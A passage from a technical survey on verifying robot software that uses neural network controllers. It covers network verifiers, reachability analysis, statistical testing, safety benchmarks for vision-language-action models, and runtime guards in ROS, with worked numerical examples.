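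Translating a contract for another tool can also change its meaning. The contract requires Agent to inspect each waypoint it reaches. In the model checker's language, the inspection action did not include the waypoint's number, so Agent could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting waypoint 5. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and added a check on Agent's own record of inspected waypoints. They acknowledge that the link between a contract and the verification of its node is not formal.

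They expect engineers to rely on testing for nodes based on neural networks. Their rules also exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle. A learned policy may well need such contracts, because its observations depend on its own earlier commands.

### How does a network verifier prove a bound?

A network verifier can replace testing for some of these contracts. The engineer supplies the network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. The verifier tries either to prove the condition for every input in those ranges or to find an input that violates it.

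Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units,

*a* = max(0, *x* + *y*) and *b* = max(0, *x* − *y*),

and its output is *v* = *a* + *b*. The engineer wants to prove that *v* never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method passes ranges from layer to layer. Both *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* lie between −2 and 2, so *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 2, and *v* is at most 4. This limit is too loose because *a* and *b* cannot both be 2 at once, since *a* reaches 2 only if *y* is 1 and *b* only if *y* is −1.

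A better method keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. When *z* is between −2 and 2, max(0, *z*) is never greater than (*z* + 2)/2, which is a straight line. Using this line for both units gives

*v* ≤ (*x* + *y* + 2)/2 + (*x* − *y* + 2)/2 = *x* + 2 ≤ 3.

The *y* terms cancel and the limit falls to 3, which is still too high. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, depending on whether a unit is on or off:

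- If *a* is off, then *v* = *b* ≤ (*x* − *y* + 2)/2 ≤ 2.
- If *a* is on and *b* is off, then *v* = *x* + *y* ≤ 2.
- If both are on, then *v* = (*x* + *y*) + (*x* − *y*) = 2*x* ≤ 2.

The output is at most 2 in every case, which proves the property. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 1.9, the verifier could have returned *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 as a counterexample, since *v* is then 2.

The straight line avoided one split, because when *a* was off, the verifier did not have to check the cases of *b* on and *b* off separately. In a large network, each additional split can double the number of cases, so tighter bounds save a lot of work.

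### What can current verifiers handle?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's annual competition. Seven tools took part in the final evaluation, on 25 sets of problems. The networks ranged from the five-input ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks to image classifiers such as VGGNet-16. The time limits for the problems in each set could total at most six hours.

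The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two techniques in the example. It bounds units with straight lines, tightens the bounds, and splits cases when the result is still too loose. It runs on graphics processors and accepts many kinds of network, including recurrent networks and transformers. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so one mistake cancelled 15 correct answers. But the best tool on each problem set received 100 points however many it solved, so the ranking does not show how many problems the tools could solve. VNN-COMP (2026) lists the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

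Manino and colleagues' figure of more than a million units, mentioned earlier, applies to small changes around a single input. A contract for a robot usually has to cover a much wider range of inputs. More units can switch on or off across that range, so even a smaller network can be harder to verify.

### Replacing a balancing robot's angle controller

A group at the University of York has connected Marabou, a neural network verifier, to a formal model of a robot's software. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (2023), Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock added neural networks to RoboChart, a language in which engineers draw robot software as connected state machines. Engineers write these models by hand instead of extracting them from code. RoboChart's tool can generate C++, but Luckcuck and colleagues note that it does not yet deploy the result in ROS automatically.

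The example is a Segway, a robot that balances on two wheels. One of its state machines receives the error *e* in the robot's angle and a second value *d*, which tracks how the error changes. It outputs

*F*(*e*, *d*) = *P* × *e* + *D* × *d*,

where *P* and *D* are constants. The team replaced this state machine with a network that has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output unit. In the formal model, each unit is a small process that waits for its inputs, weights and adds them, and passes on the result. The network can therefore run alongside the other parts of the model.

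The old state machine serves as the network's contract. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, require the network to conform to it within a tolerance *ε*. The new component must take inputs and send outputs as the old one did, and each output may differ by at most *ε* from a value the old one could have sent. They prove that conformance follows if

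|*N*(*x*) − *y*| ≤ *ε*

for every input *x* and every output *y* that the old controller allows for it, where *N* is the network. The theorem removes all the communication from the problem and leaves only a question about numbers. It applies to controllers that read all their inputs, send their outputs and start again without remembering anything.

A second theorem turns this question into searches that Marabou can run. It requires a function *F* that never decreases when an input increases. The team divides each input's range into intervals, so that each combination of intervals forms a small cell. If *l* is the cell's lowest corner and *u* its highest, then *F* lies between *F*(*l*) and *F*(*u*) throughout the cell. Marabou searches the cell for an input where

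*N*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*u*) − *ε* − *δ* or *N*(*x*) ≥ *F*(*l*) + *ε* + *δ*.

The small number *δ* is needed because Marabou does not accept strict inequalities. If Marabou finds no such input in any cell, the network stays within *ε* + *δ* of the old controller everywhere.

For example, suppose *P* is 0.6 and *D* is 0.4, and the cell covers *e* from 0.50 to 0.51 and *d* from 0.20 to 0.21. The old controller's output lies between 0.38 and 0.39. If *ε* is 0.085 and we ignore *δ*, Marabou searches for an input in this cell that makes the network output 0.305 or less, or 0.465 or more. The 2023 paper used the opposite corners, which would allow an extra error of up to 0.01 in this cell.

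Attala and colleagues used 100 intervals between 0 and 1 and set *δ* to 0.000001. They report an error bound of 0.085, or 8.5% of that range.

The contract can then be used to extend a result about the original software to the version with the network. In 2023, the team proved that with certain settings, both motor speeds equal the angle multiplied by *P*. With the network in place, the same result holds to within a tolerance. The result is about the commanded speeds, so it does not show that the robot stays upright.

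Several steps still need a person. The team had to restructure the model to separate the angle controller, which was originally part of a larger component. Attala's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, describes a fully automatic workflow and defines the translations between formal languages that it needs, but does not automate those translations. By 2025, software generated the formal model of the network, but the team was still automating that model's translation into the logic used for proofs in the theorem prover Isabelle. Marabou can produce certificates for its results, but checking them in Isabelle was also future work.

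### The number of queries

With *c* intervals per input and *n* inputs, there are *cⁿ* cells, and each needs its own Marabou query.

| Inputs | Intervals per input | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Segway) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 million |
| 69 (H1 humanoid) | 2 | about 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 69 (H1 humanoid) | 100 | 10¹³⁸ |

The 2023 paper includes every combination of intervals, but the worked condition printed in the 2025 paper uses the same interval for both inputs. If Attala and colleagues ran it that way, 100 queries would cover only the cells along the diagonal of the input square, or 1% of its area. They do not report how many queries they ran, and the bound of 0.085 is convincing only if they also covered the other cells.

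This growth comes from comparing the network with another function cell by cell. If a contract only limits the output, the whole input range can be one cell. For the H1 humanoid, checking that all 19 outputs stay between −0.8 and 0.8 takes at most 38 queries, one for each upper and lower limit. Each query may still take very long, because the verifier has to do its own splitting.

The Segway example could avoid the intervals as well. Its old controller is a linear formula, so an engineer could add it to the network as an extra layer and have the verifier bound the difference directly. This would be harder for a controller with many conditions or a large lookup table.

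### Letting a program analyser find the contract

*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that does not need a handwritten contract. A program analyser works through C code and tracks every value each variable might have. When it reaches a call to the network, it passes the possible inputs to a network analyser, which returns a set containing every possible output. The program analyser then continues with this set. In effect, it works out a new contract at each call, covering only the inputs that can occur there.

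The test program, Racetrack, is about 400 lines of C and moves a vehicle across a grid towards a goal. It calls a network with 14 inputs and 64 units in each hidden layer to choose the vehicle's acceleration for up to 50 steps. To make the task harder, the program may ignore the network's choice at any step unless the vehicle is within three cells of an obstacle.

On the smallest map, the analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal without crashing from 216 of 233 starting cells. From one other cell, it proved only that the vehicle never crashes. The analysis took about 15 minutes per starting cell on average. When the team instead assumed the network could return any output, the program analyser could not prove even the simplest crash property for any starting cell on any of the three maps.

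The two analysers also have to exchange results without losing too much detail. Suppose the network can output only move 1 or move 7. If the program analyser can store only a single range, it has to record every move from 1 to 7, including five that the network never outputs. One of those five may lead to a crash, so Christakis and colleagues used a representation that can store separate ranges.

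Racetrack suits this method because one program contains the controller, the map and the rules for moving the vehicle. A ROS node gets its observations from other programs, and its code doesn't describe how a real robot moves. An engineer would have to supply models of those programs and of the robot's motion before the analyser could work out which inputs reach the network.

### Is a provable contract strong enough?

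An old controller works well as the contract when the network is meant to imitate it. Attala mentions an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which networks cut the storage needed by a factor of 1,000. In that kind of replacement, the new outputs should stay close to the old ones. But a team training a walking policy may have no hand-written controller that walks as well, and requiring the policy to stay very close to a worse controller would rule out the improvement the team wants.

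Otherwise, an engineer has to write down what the network should do. Even a simple requirement needs care, because the engineer thinks in metres while the network may receive distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap and developed the language Vehicle to bridge it. According to Attala and colleagues, Vehicle can turn one specification into both input for Marabou and a loss function, a score that training is meant to reduce. Training can then move the network towards the property before anyone tries to prove it. Vehicle does not verify the whole system, but its developers suggest using a separate theorem prover for that.

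A contract that is easy to prove may be too weak to help. The limits on the H1's outputs keep its joint targets close to the default pose, but the robot can still fall over. The contract suggested earlier for a wheeled robot is more useful. It limits the robot's speed when an obstacle is close, and an engineer can write it as 120 queries, one for each laser distance. But each query constrains only one distance and leaves the network's other 123 inputs free, so a verifier may run out of time.

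The verifier may also find a violation for a scan that no real room could produce. The engineer can exclude such scans by adding an assumption to the contract, but must then show that the real scanner always satisfies it. If the assumption is too narrow, the proof won't cover some scans the robot will receive.

A proof also has to hold for the arithmetic the robot uses. The York group's model uses real numbers, so its tolerance would need a margin for rounding error. Verifiers can also make rounding errors. For example, α,β-CROWN calculates with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds account for floating-point arithmetic. In the competition, Kaulen and colleagues reran reported counterexamples with the ONNX Runtime library, but they could detect a wrong proof only if another tool found a valid counterexample.

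## Does a proof about messages cover the robot's motion?

Suppose a model checker has proved that a wheeled robot's controller publishes a stop command within 0.1 seconds of any laser reading below 0.4 metres. The robot can still hit someone even if every message is correct and on time. At a speed *v* of 1 metre per second, it may travel 0.1 metres before the command goes out. If its brakes slow it at a rate *a* of 1 metre per second squared, it then needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 0.5 metres to stop. It would hit a person standing 0.4 metres away at about 0.6 metres per second.

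At half that speed, the same robot would stop in under 0.2 metres. The proof about messages is the same in both cases because the model doesn't include braking. ROS code doesn't describe how the robot brakes either. A project may include a file with the robot's dimensions and masses, but that file won't cover how slippery the floor is or where people walk. This limit also applies to hand-written controllers.

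Proving that the robot never hits a person also requires a model of how people move. If people can walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second, no controller can satisfy the property, because someone can walk into a parked robot. An engineer might instead prove that the robot has always stopped before any contact. That proof requires a limit on walking speed and a distance at which the laser reliably detects people.

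### Following a set of states

Bacci and Parker's method, which follows boxes of pendulum states from one step to the next, is a form of closed-loop reachability analysis. At each control step, a tool for this analysis bounds the network's outputs over the current set of states, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set containing every possible next state. It must also check the states the robot passes through between control steps.

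As a small example, the one-unit network from the earlier sections commands a speed of zero within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. At any greater distance *d*, the speed is *v* = *d* − 0.4, so the robot slows down as it approaches. Suppose the robot holds each speed for half a second, which makes the next distance *d* − 0.5*v*. It starts between 1.0 and 1.2 metres away and must never get closer than 0.4 metres.

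Over the starting range, the network outputs a speed between 0.6 and 0.8. The smallest possible next distance is therefore 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over this new range, the network outputs a speed between 0.2 and 0.5, so the next distance lies between 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8.

| Time | Calculated distances | Distances the robot can really have |
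|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 to 1.2 m | 1.0 to 1.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 to 0.9 m | 0.7 to 0.8 m |
| 1 s | 0.35 to 0.8 m | 0.55 to 0.6 m |

The value 0.35 is a false alarm. The calculation combined the closest distance with the speed that the network outputs at the farthest distance, and no real robot would have both at once. The true range halves at each step, while the calculated range grows by half.

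Splitting the starting range in two raises the lowest calculated distance after one second to 0.45 metres. This removes the false alarm, but it returns at the third step, when the lowest calculated distance is 0.31 metres. Keeping track of how the speed depends on the distance works better. Substituting *v* = *d* − 0.4 gives a next distance of 0.5*d* + 0.2, from which the exact ranges follow. For larger networks, tools carry approximate formulas of this kind from step to step.

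The same formula also gives a proof for unlimited time. It turns every distance between 0.4 and 1.2 metres into one between 0.4 and 0.8, so a robot that starts in the first range never leaves it. Engineers can't always find such a range, and no algorithm can answer every reachability question over unlimited time. Most analyses therefore cover only a fixed number of seconds of motion.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

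ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. No network had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and no controller had more than 12 inputs.

One benchmark is similar to the braking example. A car is following another at about 30 metres per second when the car in front suddenly brakes. The property requires that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved it, the slowest in 3.2 seconds. The table compares this result with four harder cases.

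| System | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking cars | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
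| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

For the cart, the CORA analysis used only 40% of the width of each variable's starting range, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's calculated set "explodes over time", as in the false alarm in the braking example. The tools also found real faults, and three tools showed that a simplified aeroplane leaves its allowed range.

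Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The obstacle benchmark has a second network of the same size, which its developers trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 2.3 seconds to verify this set-trained network, compared with 412 seconds for the ordinary one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network.

A result about motion holds only for the update rate in the model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds that command between updates. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes the controller reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same network misses the target. An engineer therefore needs the timing analysis to show that the ROS software keeps to the update rate in the model.

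The Unitree Go2 walking policy described earlier has 896 hidden units, which is within the competition's range, but it has 188 inputs, and five seconds of walking take 250 control steps. The equations of motion also change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, and none of the 12 benchmarks involves a legged robot. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems had barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become up to several times faster.

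The earlier problem also applies to robots with cameras, since no formula describes the images a robot might see. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a second network that turns a state into an image, and tests this on four control problems. The resulting proof covers the images this network generates, and whether it also covers the robot depends on how closely those images match the camera's.

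### What do 300 clean runs show?

For a policy that is too large for reachability analysis, an engineer can run it many times and count failures. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The probability of *N* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about

3 / *N*

at 95% confidence, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs support a claim that the policy fails at most 1% of the time. A limit of one in a million takes three million clean runs, or nearly six years at a minute each. The size of the network doesn't enter the formula, just as the number of states didn't matter in statistical checks of hand-built ROS 2 models.

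One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. An engineer who fixes the fault can't delete that run and keep the other 299, because those runs tested the policy before the fix.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this test into training. They begin with a small region of starting states in which a conventional linear controller is provably safe, given a simplified model of the robot. They train a network on that region and test it on new random starts. They add any failures to the training set. Once the network passes, they enlarge the region and repeat.

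Passing means 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs break a safety limit or score below a stated minimum. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 459 in a row without a failure. The final regions were 6.14 times the original volume for a cart with a pole and 224 times for a quadrotor. Networks trained by four common reinforcement learning methods failed in 7% to 20% of runs in the enlarged cart region and 15% to 54% in the enlarged quadrotor region.

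Repeated testing weakens the guarantee somewhat. A policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has nearly a 1% chance of passing one test by luck. If training produced 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 18%. Curcio and colleagues restart the test after every change, which keeps each result valid on its own but doesn't correct for the number of attempts.

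The guarantee also depends on drawing the starting states evenly from the whole region. The quadrotor's region has 12 dimensions, so almost all of its volume is near the edge. The inner region, half as wide in every direction, holds only 0.02% of the volume. A test of 459 runs would probably include no starts there, even though a drone that takes off from a steady hover would always start there.

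On the real machines, Curcio and colleagues measured tracking error and completion time, not failure rates. The network trained with added noise tracked its waypoints more accurately than the linear controller, which failed on the quadrotor when a large fan blew at it. The two earliest quadrotor networks had passed the statistical test on the original small region, but neither completed a flight in a second, more detailed simulator. The flight may have taken them outside that region, or a difference between the two simulators may have caused the failures.

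### Scoring recorded runs against temporal rules

Measuring a failure rate requires a definition of failure, and signal temporal logic can express one that depends on time. It also gives each run a robustness score, which Manganaris and colleagues explain measures how strongly the run satisfies or violates the property. For example, if speed must always stay below 90, a run that peaks at 102 scores −12.

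*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to model how a regulator might assess a robot without access to its network. The regulator writes the rules and scores 100 recorded runs. The designer then changes the training reward and trains the policy further, and the regulator scores 100 new runs. Sakano and colleagues tried this on a driver in the video game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

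| Rule | Runs that satisfied it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Kart: don't accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

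The average gain in the table is 39.5 percentage points. The paper gives 43.8, apparently because it counts the rise from 9% to 36% as 53 points. The first TurtleBot policy was under-trained, so some of its improvement may come from the extra training rather than the regulator's feedback.

The best result, one failure in 100 runs, is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.7%, and retraining did not change the score of the worst departure from the track. Sakano and colleagues say their method does not address rare events or how well the runs cover the possible situations. The abstract reports a 27% improvement on a real TurtleBot3, but the account of that experiment describes only a smoother path. The 27% figure matches the simulated gain for sharp turns.

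### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bottle in the rack" and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, a widely tested example, has about seven billion weights. Two studies in 2026 checked such models against temporal-logic rules by examining simulated runs.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines ten rule templates for household tasks. One requires the robot to keep a stable grasp on an object from pickup until release. Another forbids the robot from touching clean items after raw food until it has sanitised its gripper. Software turns each rule into a finite state machine that checks a run step by step and moves to a failure state if the run breaks the rule.

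Unlike a model checker, the state machine checks only one run at a time. Its verdict is exact, given the software's definition of events such as a stable grasp. A claim that something "eventually" happens is also easier to refute, because "eventually" now means "before the recording ends".

Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, because otherwise a robot that never picked anything up would get a perfect score for not dropping things. They tested seven policies and found that more successful ones were not necessarily safer. *MANIGUARD* (2026) applies similar step-by-step checks to simulated manipulation tasks.

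*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic to score 24 policies on two existing sets of tasks. Its limits include 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for objects the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it is carrying. On the tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs. On the kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. The most successful kitchen policy completed 82% of its runs but kept to the rules in only 50%.

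Some of these violations may reflect problems with the rules more than with the robots. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. Either the task can't be done gently enough or the limit is wrong for it. Contact forces are also hard to simulate. The simulator calculates contact only once per time step, which smooths out brief impacts. On the tabletop tasks, a typical excess force lasted a single control step. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs had violations. The simulated scenes contain no people, so a perfect score would not show that a robot is safe around them.

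Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) consider full foundation models far too large for current verifiers, so in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* they let a much smaller network choose the robot's action. The large model condenses its images and instruction into a few numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, receives these numbers along with readings from safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances.

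A typical property is that the small network never chooses "forward" when the laser detects an obstacle close in front. The proof has to hold for every combination of numbers the large model could send, so it remains valid even if the large model completely misreads the scene. In the version with a vision-language-action model, the verifier certified 91.2% of the small network's possible inputs. In the other simulations, the share ranged from 78.9% to 99.4%. A separate check during operation handles the remaining inputs.

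The certificate is itself statistical, giving 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume contains violations. But a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. If it were 100 times more likely to be in some small region than under an even spread, Corsi and colleagues' bound would allow violations in up to about 46% of steps.

Each of these properties covers a single decision, not a sequence of them, and refers to sensor readings instead of the robot's surroundings. If 11 laser beams are evenly spaced over 180 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, which is wide enough for a person's leg to fit between them. Corsi and colleagues saw no collisions in 18 runs on a real robot with the extra check switched on, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. That is a clear improvement, but after only 18 runs without a collision,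 the true rate could still be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence.

*CertVLA* (2026) instead proves guarantees for when an attacker alters a limited part of the camera image. These guarantees relate the robot's certified actions to what the model would predict with the altered part erased. They cover task completion only if the model also succeeds throughout the run with parts of the image masked. They don't include a rule about force or distance, so a model that bumps into shelves without any attack could still receive the certificate.

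### Test conditions and simulators

Each kind of evidence depends on different assumptions:

| Evidence | Assumption about the conditions | Assumption about the simulator or equations |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability proof | The robot starts inside the chosen set | The equations allow everything the robot and its surroundings can do |
| Clean runs in simulation | Real conditions occur about as often as in the test | A run that would fail in reality also fails in simulation |
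| Violation rates on a benchmark | The robot's tasks resemble the benchmark's | The simulator gets quantities such as contact force right |
| Proof about a small final network | The sensors report what matters | None, but the step from readings to motion needs its own argument |
| Clean runs on the real robot | Real conditions occur about as often as in the test | None |

A small error in the equations can mean that a reachability proof doesn't hold for the real robot. Suppose the robot in the braking example stands on a gentle slope and rolls an extra 2 centimetres towards the obstacle every half second. It passes the 0.4-metre limit, where the network commands a speed of zero, and keeps rolling until it touches the obstacle. The analysis would have found this fault if the engineer had included the slope as a disturbance of up to 2 centimetres per step.

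With clean runs, an engineer can allow for a limited difference between conditions in the test and in use. If no situation is more than five times as likely in use as it was in the test, a 1% limit on the failure rate becomes a 5% limit. But if the test left out a situation, such as a wet floor or a running child, the clean runs set no limit on failures in that situation.

A mismatch between simulator and robot adds to the failure rate. If at most 1% of simulated runs fail, and at most another 1% of real runs fail where the matching simulated run would succeed, the real failure rate is at most 2%. Showing that the second figure is below 1% takes about 300 real runs without such a mismatch, or about five hours at a minute each. If the robot gets through all 300 without failing, those runs alone support a 1% limit on the real failure rate. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding faults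 before those runs and for trying situations too dangerous to stage with a real person.

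## What can be proved about the code around the policy?

When a policy is too large to analyse, an engineer can put a guard between it and the motors. The guard is a short hand-written node that checks or changes the policy's commands. The engineer then assumes nothing about the policy and models it as an unconstrained node, which can send any well-typed message at any time. Any property that holds in this model holds for every network, including any the team trains later. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that the safety case should rest on the gate (here, the guard), not the component behind it.

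### A guard for the learned Controller

In the Teleop, Base and Controller example, suppose a launch file renames the learned Controller's output from `/cmd` to `/cmd_raw`. A new node, Guard, subscribes to `/cmd_raw` and to Base's readings on `/dat`, and publishes on `/cmd`. In simplified C++, its logic is:

```
int last = 0;          // latest value from Controller
int heard = 0;         // when it arrived, in ms
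bool clear = false;    // true after an all-clear

void onRaw(Cmd m) { last = m.val; heard = now(); }

void onDat(Dat m) {
  clear = (m.val == 1);
  if (m.val == 0) publish(0, "stop");
}

void onTimer() {       // every 20 ms
  bool fresh = now() - heard < 100;
  bool ok = clear && fresh && last >= 0 && last <= 100;
  publish(ok ? last : 0, "");
}
```

In HPL, the HAROS property language, Guard's specification has five rules:

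- `globally: no /cmd{val not in 0 to 100}`. Every command is in range.
- `globally: /cmd{val!=0} requires /dat{val=1}`. Guard sends only zeros until the first all-clear.
- `after /dat{val=0} until /dat{val!=0}: no /cmd{val!=0}`. From a danger reading until the next all-clear, every command is 0.
- `globally: /cmd{msg="stop"} requires /dat{val=0}`. The text "stop" appears only after a danger reading.
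- `globally: /dat{val=0} causes /cmd{val=0}`. A danger reading eventually leads to a command of 0.

The range property now holds for any network. The extracted graph shows that only Guard publishes on `/cmd`. If Controller sends 500, Guard sends 0 instead. The "stop" property, which failed in the original system, also holds, because Guard writes that text itself and only when it handles a danger reading.

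Guard's rules almost repeat the system properties, so the model checker mainly confirms that the nodes are connected correctly. We still have to show that Guard's code obeys the rules, which is much easier than proving the same about a neural network. The code has two `publish` calls. One always sends 0, and the other sends `last` only after testing it.

The third rule applies once Guard handles a danger reading, not when Base publishes it. The Electrum model sets no limit on delivery time, so Guard may forward a speed of 80 while the reading is still on its way. Even when the reading is in Guard's queue, Guard can send one more command of 80 if its executor runs timers first.

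Proving a limit on that delay requires a timed model, and so does checking the timeout. If Controller crashes just after Guard handles one of its messages, Guard sends a zero the first time its timer runs at least 100 milliseconds after that message. The timer runs every 20 milliseconds, so the zero goes out within 120 milliseconds of the message, plus any delay from Guard's other callbacks. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 12 centimetres in 120 milliseconds.

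| Claim | What the engineer checks | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Only Guard publishes on `/cmd` | The graph of every launch configuration | HAROS |
| Commands stay between 0 and 100 | Guard's code | Program verifier |
| A danger reading overrides the policy | Guard's code and its subscription to `/dat` | Program verifier and HAROS |
| Silence from the policy leads to a zero in time | Guard's timer and callbacks | UPPAAL |

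It does not follow that the robot ever moves. If a person asks for a speed of 50, an unconstrained Controller can keep sending 0 forever. Guard can block a bad command but cannot replace it with a good one, so proving that the robot moves still requires a contract on the network.

### Ways around the guard

The proof depends on wiring that one line in a launch file can change. None of these changes affects the code of Guard or Controller:

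| Change | What reaches Base |
|---|---|
| The launch file no longer renames Controller's output | Controller's unchecked commands, mixed with Guard's zeros |
| A joystick node also publishes on `/cmd` | The joystick's unchecked commands, mixed with Guard's |
| The launch file renames Guard's `/dat` input | Only zeros |
| The launch file renames Guard's output | Nothing |

The first two changes make the range proof fail, and the checker would return a run in which 500 reaches Base directly. The third is harmless only because `clear` is initialized to false. If the programmer had initialized it to true, Guard would forward the policy's commands without ever receiving a danger reading, and the range property would still pass.

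A second source of commands can easily arise, as in AgRob V16, the vineyard robot. According to Carvalho and colleagues, its multiplexer collects commands from the safety controller, the joystick and, in the `map` configuration only, the path planner. A guard between the safety controller and the multiplexer would miss commands from the joystick and the path planner. The guard has to sit after the multiplexer, and the engineer has to check every configuration separately.

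A bypass may not appear in an incomplete graph. A cautious check of a graph extracted with HAROS, the tool by Santos and colleagues, therefore treats every unresolved or conditional publisher of velocity commands as a possible publisher on `/cmd`. The check can still miss a bypass if HAROS fails to detect the publisher at all.

### A guard on a nuclear inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a guard for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. A small agent outside ROS reads the laser scans and requests a stop when anything is within 5 centimetres. A ROS 1 node called `cmd_vel_interceptor` normally forwards the navigation software's commands, but replaces them with zeros after a stop request.

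The team modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny proved automatically that every output is zero while a stop request is active and equals the input otherwise. The node on the robot is written in Python, so the proof applies to it only if the two versions match, and they may not. The article says that forwarding resumes when stop requests cease, but in the Dafny model only an explicit "false" message ends the stop.

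The Dafny model also sends a zero only when it receives the next velocity command. If the navigation software sent one fast command and then crashed, the model would send nothing more. Guard avoids this by publishing from its `/dat` callback and its timer.

A model checker showed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent adds the belief that it has stopped itself after requesting the stop, so this doesn't show that the wheels have stopped. The test environment printed in the paper also supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full environment never supplies "too close" either, the property holds without the agent ever having to react.

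In laboratory tests, the team moved obstacles around, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. However, the verification includes no deadlines, and 5 centimetres leaves little room to stop. Even if it reacts instantly, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop within that distance only if it is moving slower than about 0.32 metres per second.

### Generating monitors with ROSMonitoring

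Engineers can also generate guards from rules. ROSMonitoring reads a list of topics, generates Python monitor nodes, and changes the launch files so that messages pass through the monitors. Each monitor sends its messages to a separate program, the oracle, which checks them against a temporal-logic rule. The monitor can log violations or filter them out. Filtering out a command may not stop the robot. If the monitor drops a speed command of 500, the motors may continue at the earlier speed of 80.

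Messages on different topics can reach a monitor in the wrong order, so a response may seem to come before its cause. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) added an optional buffer that restores the order. The buffer waits until it holds at least one message from every monitored channel, then releases the oldest message.

They tested this on software that reports a drone's battery level. Without the buffer, monitoring added a negligible delay to service calls but gave frequent false alarms in every run. With the buffer, every verdict was correct, but messages had to wait for a rare service call. The second call came at about the 60th battery message, so at 25 messages a second, the earliest messages would have waited over two seconds.

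This buffer would be dangerous in the guarded example because, if Controller stopped sending messages, the buffer for `/cmd_raw` would stay empty and the monitor would never release a danger reading. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues planned to add timeouts. Their ROS 2 version monitored services but did not reorder messages.

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the ROS 2 version of ROSMonitoring to actions, which are long-running tasks such as driving to a position. An action uses three services and two topics. If a monitor simply dropped a forbidden request, the client would wait forever for an answer, so the monitor has to send a valid rejection or, if the task has already started, cancel it.

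They tried three rules on a simulated mobile robot with an arm:

- Navigation may start only when the arm is folded or in its carrying position.
- No new arm movement may start during navigation.
- No new request to open the gripper may start during navigation.

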